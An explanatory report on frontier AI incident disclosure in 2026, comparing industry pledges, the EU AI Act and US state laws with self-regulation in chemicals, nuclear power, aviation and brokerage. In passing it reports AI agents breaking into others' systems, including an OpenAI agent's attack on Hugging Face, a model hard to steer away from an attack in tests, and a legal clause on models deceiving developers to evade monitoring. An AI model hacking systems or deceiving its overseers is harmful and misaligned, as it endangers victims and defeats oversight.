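The clearest consequences were for OpenAI in Australia. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise at a parliamentary hearing. He promised the company would notify victims immediately in future and said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches. According to Information Age, the affair gave the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

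Much of the anger was about the delay. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that how it informed the government was unacceptable. Kwon seemed to accept the criticism, telling the hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI would probably have faced less criticism if it had contacted the government in August.

The company might have had even less trouble if it had said nothing. Australian security agencies had not detected the breach, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs either. The Australian inquiry gives a company that cares only about avoiding trouble a reason to report quickly if it reports at all. It does not necessarily give that company a reason to report, unless the company expects someone like Transluce to find the incident anyway.

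The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the US government was not bringing charges against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) compared the attack to the Morris worm, an early computer worm that was also an escaped experiment. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so staying silent might have delayed such questions for OpenAI but could not have prevented them.

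The other consequences are largely unknown. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch, and none answered. It is also unclear whether any developer lost customers. If one did, it would be hard to tell how much of the loss came from disclosing the incident rather than from the incident itself.

Anthropic has published unflattering findings despite the possible drawbacks. In September it disclosed a fourth case of a model getting into someone else's systems, which Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. In October it disclosed the false police tip. Later that month, it said that its model Mythos 5 had been very difficult to steer away from an attack during the British institute's tests, even after the company told the model it was dealing with real people.

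## What common rules do frontier developers now have?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had a lot of freedom to decide when to disclose the failures of 2026, but they do have some rules in common. Several large companies share safety warnings under a private agreement, and most leading developers have signed pledges in Washington or Paris. The EU and a few American states have also passed laws, and only these carry penalties.

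### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as a criminal group that is using AI to write malicious software
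- capabilities of concern, such as a new ability to help with biological weapons.

No regulator checks that members share the information they should, and a member that withholds it risks little more than its reputation with the others. Still, the agreement lets developers warn each other without the drawbacks of a public report.

Customers and lawmakers don't receive the warnings and can't tell how well the agreement works. For example, Google and Meta may have learned through the Forum about the faulty test set-up at the contractor Irregular, but they may instead have heard from Irregular itself or not found out until much later.

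### A self-regulator without a government

In July 2026, Hassabis, who was then running Google's AI work, proposed an American organisation that would test leading AI models before their public release. He stepped down in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that he expected the industry to provide most of the organisation's funding. The organisation would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power to run tests on a large scale.

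Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a private body, but it gets much of its power from the government. American brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises FINRA.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted federal oversight at first. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that this plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies now intend to set up their own body without the government, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

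The Authority does not seem to have launched yet. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which broke the story in September, describes only a plan to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, though some news aggregators write as if the Authority had already launched.

Without the government's backing, the Authority's enforcement would be much weaker. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business, but a developer that the Authority expelled could keep selling its models unless customers or insurers insisted on membership or a law required it. The Authority could probably still help companies that want to be careful and need to know that their rivals are careful too, as in the assurance game. It would struggle with a company that gains by breaking its promise.

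### What Amodei has asked for

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that laws that only require transparency are no longer enough. He supported such laws in 2025 because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and he thought detailed rules might impose pointless work while missing the real dangers. He now wants the United States to regulate frontier models roughly as it regulates aircraft.

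Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing power threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block its release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

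The plan he published in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relies less on new law. Its first two steps, described earlier, are embedded evaluators and an agreement among developers in democratic countries, and its third is global cooperation. The agreement may need an antitrust waiver. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have made promises, both on the first step alone, and either company could break its promise without being fined.

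### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. PPC Land (2026) reports that on 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of powerful models before their release. He had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety 17 months earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.) Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, as well as Musk for his AI company and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

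1. It monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The signatories also state that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The accord is a common rule, but under it each company is expected to look after its own models, and none of the four layers makes a company responsible for another's.

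Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies are supposed to work out standards at regular meetings. Until they do, a company could claim to comply whether it gives a demanding auditor full access or a lenient one only brief access. If the Standards Authority ever certifies auditors, these claims could become easier to compare.

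Officials and the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" for its board committee to have met.

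These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises. But the accord has no penalty for missing them, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. An auditor could report a serious weakness to the board without customers or competitors hearing of it.

### The Paris call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Musk's company is also missing from the published lists.

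The published lists of signatories differ slightly. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, as it omits Sakana AI. BetaKit notes that the declaration is open to new signatories, which could explain the extra governments but not the missing company.

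The Paris text emphasises joint responsibility more than the White House Accord does. Its signatories declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and they call protecting the public a collective responsibility. But they accept that each party, including each firm, is still accountable according to its role.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. The most useful promise may be to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare them.

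The promises about incidents are weaker. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) stresses the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting, among other areas, but its signatories only recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to report anything specific.

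According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and BetaKit reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Google and Meta have not signed, so it offers little assurance to a signatory worried about those two rivals.

King Charles III launched a still looser set of principles, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, on 4 December. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended the launch. One principle is that developers and those who deploy AI "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National reports that the principles, which have the industry's backing, are not meant to shape future regulation.

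### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. It can therefore apply to Chinese developers, which have signed neither the White House Accord nor the Paris call. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

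The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks and protect the model from theft. It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

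A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The code gives companies the following deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

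| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies that sign the chapter on safety must also give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The public gets at most a summary of the reports that the AI Office sees in full.

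The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

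### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. The most demanding parts of SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

As signed, the law requires these large developers to:

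- publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish any significant change to the framework within 30 days and justify it
- summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and describe how far third-party evaluators were involved
- send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four cases:

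1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
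4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Under SB 53, no state official approves the framework or tests the model. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes false statements or breaks its own framework. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation, which makes such problems harder to hide.

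New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

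Illinois followed with SB 315, which deals with independent audits. Audits can catch a developer that leaves out bad test results. Amodei groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as transparency measures that Anthropic helped pass.

The American penalties are small compared with the gains from haste in the economic models. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be about $600 million, while California's maximum of $1 million would be 0.005% of revenue. In the earlier two-firm example with a $10 billion market, a firm gained $1 billion by being hasty while its rival was careful, so a $1 million fine would not have changed its decision. However, California's maximum applies to each violation, and a company that hid an incident would also face publicity if the attorney general sued.

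### No federal law, and no override of the states

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December. Congress also had not overridden, or pre-empted, the states' laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill.

The Trump administration then tried to bypass Congress. In December 2025, an executive order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that none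 of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to erase a state's law.

Even so, such pressure may have an effect before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, after Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the original. It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the July bill covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill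 would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws on frontier AI.

In November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a floor. If Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident, the July version might prevent states from demanding a report any sooner. Under a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, while California would have to shorten its usual 15 days to ten.

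*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new ones. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November, so she may have a better chance in the new Congress in January. But Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

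At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued that companies need consistent rules in all 50 states. He said that differing definitions and duties are especially expensive for small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had stepped in because Congress had not, and that they can try different approaches. He also objected to a three-year block on new state rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Schruers's point about small firms applies less to the frontier laws than to AI laws in general, because the California and New York frontier laws put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

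### Which rules bring bad news to light?

The table compares the main rules, from the loosest to the most binding.

| Rule | Who it covers | Who checks | Deadline to report an incident | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | No outside body | None known | None known |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Companies that join | The Authority | Undecided | Undecided |
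| Paris call | Signatories, but not Google or Meta | No common inspector | None | None |
| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Nvidia | An auditor that each company hires | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Attorney general | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
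| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | State office and attorney general | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Many of these duties are things leading developers already did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks well before any law required them, and usually published a system card with a new model. That may be one reason Anthropic could support SB 53 without giving up much.

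Making a voluntary practice mandatory can still matter. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they release it. In 2025, Google and xAI each published a report weeks after releasing a model, and they would now risk a penalty in California for doing so. But the law does not count giving access to a model as a release if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company might argue that an "experimental" release is exempt.

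Before SB 53, a company could quietly ignore its own published framework, but now the attorney general can take it to court and seek a penalty. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training less than two months after the law took effect. The newer wording carries less legal risk, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and the timing may be a coincidence.

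Incident reports are the disclosures developers would most like to avoid, and the laws set short deadlines for them. New York allows 3 days, the EU code 5 and California 15. OpenAI took at least 29 days to email the Australian government after its security team recorded the Medicare breach, so it would have missed all three deadlines if they had run from that day. Anthropic announced its three break-ins six days after finding them, which is well within California's limit but a day too late for the EU code if it told the AI Office no sooner than the public.

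In most of these cases, though, the California deadline probably didn't apply. Nobody is known to have died or been physically injured in the 2026 break-ins, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The remaining clause, on deceiving the developer, might cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI could argue that they did not deceive it or did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code covers cyberattacks more directly, but it is less clear how European law applies to a model that was still in training in the United States.

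The public may not find out about a failure even when the developer has to report it. Reports under California's SB 53 go to a state office and are exempt from public-records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries. EU reports go to the AI Office. Officials may learn of a failure that the developer wanted to hide, but SB 53 does not require the developer to warn the victim.

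The deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident or determines that one has occurred, so they don't address slow detection. The EU's duty to track serious incidents and the internal monitoring that companies promised in the White House Accord address it more directly. How much they help will depend on whether the AI Office and the auditors check that companies are looking for failures as well as reporting the ones they find.

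## How well has self-regulation worked in other dangerous industries?

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have many predecessors. American chemical makers, nuclear power companies and stockbrokers have policed themselves for decades, with very different results. A government agency runs aviation's shared incident-reporting system, so that system isn't self-regulation, but it shows how to get people to admit failures they would rather hide.

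| | Chemicals: Responsible Care | Nuclear power: Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Aviation: NASA's reporting system | Stockbroking: Financial Industry Regulatory Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What set it off | Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Airliner crash near Washington, 1974 | Stock market crash of 1929 and later reforms |
| Who takes part | All members of the trade association | Every company that runs a US nuclear plant | Any aviation worker who chooses to report | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public |
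| Who checks | The firms themselves at first, outside certifiers from 2005 | Visiting teams that include staff from other plants | NASA analysts, who don't verify the reports | The authority's own examiners |
| What stands behind it | Expulsion, in theory | Peer pressure, insurers and a federal regulator | A federal regulator that can waive penalties | Fines and expulsion, under federal supervision |
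| What happened to safety | Probably fewer accidents at first, but no less pollution | Large improvement, cause hard to prove | Many hazards found, effect on accidents unknown | No simple measure, and some serious failures |

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

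In 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it didn't specify what results a company had to achieve. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each company decided by how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

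Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but by the time King and Lenox published their study in 2000, it had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the code.

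King and Lenox could test whether this worked because American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government since 1987. They used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Measured against similar plants, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant under a stricter method that compares each firm with itself over time. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it slowed improvement.

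The industry's overall toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have shifted critics' attention to firms that had not joined. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more fully, which could explain part of the results.

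### Why a weak scheme attracts the wrong firms

Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme mainly attracts the people or firms its organizers least want. Suppose a safety scheme charges a fee of 2 and checks nothing. A dirty firm gains 4 from the scheme's label because it has a lot to hide, and a clean firm gains only 1 because people already trust it. The dirty firm joins, for a net gain of 2, and the clean firm stays out.

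Now suppose inspectors make every member follow the code, which costs a clean firm 1 and a dirty firm 5. The label now shows that a firm follows the code, so it is worth 4 to a clean firm as well. The clean firm joins, for a net gain of 1. The dirty firm would lose 3, so it stays out.

Strict checks make the label reliable, but in a voluntary scheme they also drive away the firms that most need to improve. A strict scheme can cover those firms only if they have to join or staying out would hurt them badly.

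Lenox doubted that Responsible Care worked because it was cheap to join and easy to ignore, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). After an accident, a member company could also tell a court that it had followed accepted practice, and that protection gave it less reason to make an effort.

But adverse selection explains only part of the membership. Companies that were large, had famous names or made little besides chemicals were also more likely to belong. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, and some may have been willing to do more than their share to repair it.

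### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

If dirty firms are more likely to join, a simple comparison of members with non-members can make a useful programme look harmful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking for factors that might lead a company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. In their example, local pressure to clean up a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might encourage Dow to join, which would bring all its plants into the programme. But that pressure would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

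In a draft of the study, they applied this method to 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found no sign that Responsible Care reduced pollution per employee. The effect of membership was probably somewhere between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. The version published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, which would cancel out about four years of the industry's average progress.

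The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

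Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants at member firms and 1.12 at other firms. They still conclude that the programme helped, because they estimate that members would have had 4.31 without it. That is nearly four times the actual rate at other firms' plants, a very large gap even given that members tended to have larger plants in dirtier lines of business.

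The result is also statistically significant only at the 10% level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants at other firms, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants a year, which would still avoid about $180 million of losses a year. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but the 69% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

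Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents just by being more attentive. Responsible Care encouraged this through safety audits and regional meetings where chief executives pressured each other. Reducing pollution often takes expensive new equipment, and several pollutants in the data were unregulated, so a company might gain nothing by cutting them. The programme seems to have worked where it reminded companies to do what was already in their interest.

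Even that benefit may not have lasted. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) applied a similar method to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that other companies caught up.

### Outside certification came late

The trade association tightened its checks in 1996 by introducing reviews by other companies, but these didn't make members much more open. In 1992, campaigners had called 192 facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those answered every question. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

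From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an independent third party. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. But a later study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), compared emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification. Another, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

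These results are a warning for the White House Accord, which relies on outside auditors, because certifiers can confirm that a company has the right procedures even if those procedures achieve little. The results don't prove that certification was useless, since a small improvement could be hard to detect.

Responsible Care may have done more for the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up the programme. That is good for careful companies, which suffer less for a rival's mistakes, but less good for the public if the industry regains trust without reducing pollution. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see the problem, whereas fishermen who share a fishery can't restore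 its stocks through publicity.

### Nuclear power: inspection by one's peers

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The operators knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of their plants, and Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, took the title of his book on the industry from this dependence. (They were also partly liable for each other's accidents, under a law that pools the cost.)

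INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other plants and visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work as well as check documents, and INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public never sees the scores, but the industry's chief executives learn them at a private annual meeting, where an executive whose plant did badly has to face everyone whose business that plant puts at risk.

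Bad scores also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the mutual insurer owned by the plant operators takes them into account. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO's inspectors are far better than the government's, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This solves the problem of unsafe firms staying out of a strict scheme.

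The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can shut a plant down. Rees calls it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally keeps its findings from the public, but King and Lenox report that it twice revealed an assessment to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, needed the government regulator's power behind it at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment, and the company's two most senior executives left soon afterwards. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the shutdown was costing the company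 money.

Rees considers INPO a surprising success, and the industry's record did improve. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times. By the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, since the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators lose money whenever a reactor stops. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm joins a scheme at the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare the members with.

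INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The leak that caused the damage had gone on for years while both INPO and the government were overseeing the plant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) states that each operator is solely responsible for running its own plants safely, while the NRC has a legal duty to check that it does. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) did not make the industry jointly responsible for each plant.

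### Aviation: protection for people who report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

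The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports the following year. Its analysts read each report, sometimes call the sender for more information, and remove identifying details before adding it to a database. They also report urgent hazards to people who can fix them.

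To encourage reporting, the FAA normally waives the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, even if the FAA finds out about the violation in some other way. It can still put the violation on the pilot's record. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the past five years.

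This bargain works only because the FAA can punish pilots. If it never suspended anyone, pilots would gain nothing from an offer to waive the suspension. An AI developer that has no legal duty to report a failure, and faces no penalty for the failure itself, would gain little from the same offer.

NASA has received more than two million voluntary aviation safety reports, but it warns that they can't show how common a problem is. If pilots report 100 near misses at an airport one year and 200 the next, the airport may have become more dangerous, or a new alarm may have made pilots notice more of them. The reports also depend on what people understood at the time and whether they chose to report it. American law therefore still requires airlines to report accidents and certain serious incidents to the government.

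Flying has become far safer since 1974, but the reporting system is only one of many possible reasons. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA made airlines install devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

Someone also has to act on the data. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other there.

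### Brokers: compulsory membership and its failures

The AI companies are modelling their planned body on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, which has much stronger powers than Responsible Care. Congress authorised a self-regulator for brokers in 1938, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) began work the following year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, whose examiners inspect firms and monitor trading. Brokers can appeal against FINRA's penalties to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

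These powers didn't stop the NASD from going easy on its members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many popular shares on Nasdaq hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

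Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history, had been chairman of Nasdaq and a board member of NASD, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. NASD and its successor, FINRA, examined his brokerage for decades without discovering the fraud, which collapsed in 2008. FINRA said the fraud took place in his investment advisory business, which it had no power to inspect. The SEC did have that power and missed the fraud too, despite several detailed warnings, so government supervision can also fail to catch deliberate fraud.

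The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used the disciplinary records that FINRA publishes to study misconduct among American financial advisers. They found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterward, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Publishing disciplinary records is useful, but it may not change much if customers don't read them and other firms hire the offenders anyway.

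None of this shows that investors would have been better off without a self-regulator. Nobody knows how many frauds FINRA has prevented, and the SEC would need far more staff to do FINRA's work.

### What AI developers could copy

INPO and NASA's reporting system look like the most useful models. In both, somebody outside the company sees evidence of failures, and a government agency can penalise carelessness. Both keep some information confidential, and the people who provide it don't usually lose customers as a result. The planned AI Authority could copy the inspections and the confidentiality, but it doesn't yet have a government agency to turn to when a member ignores it.

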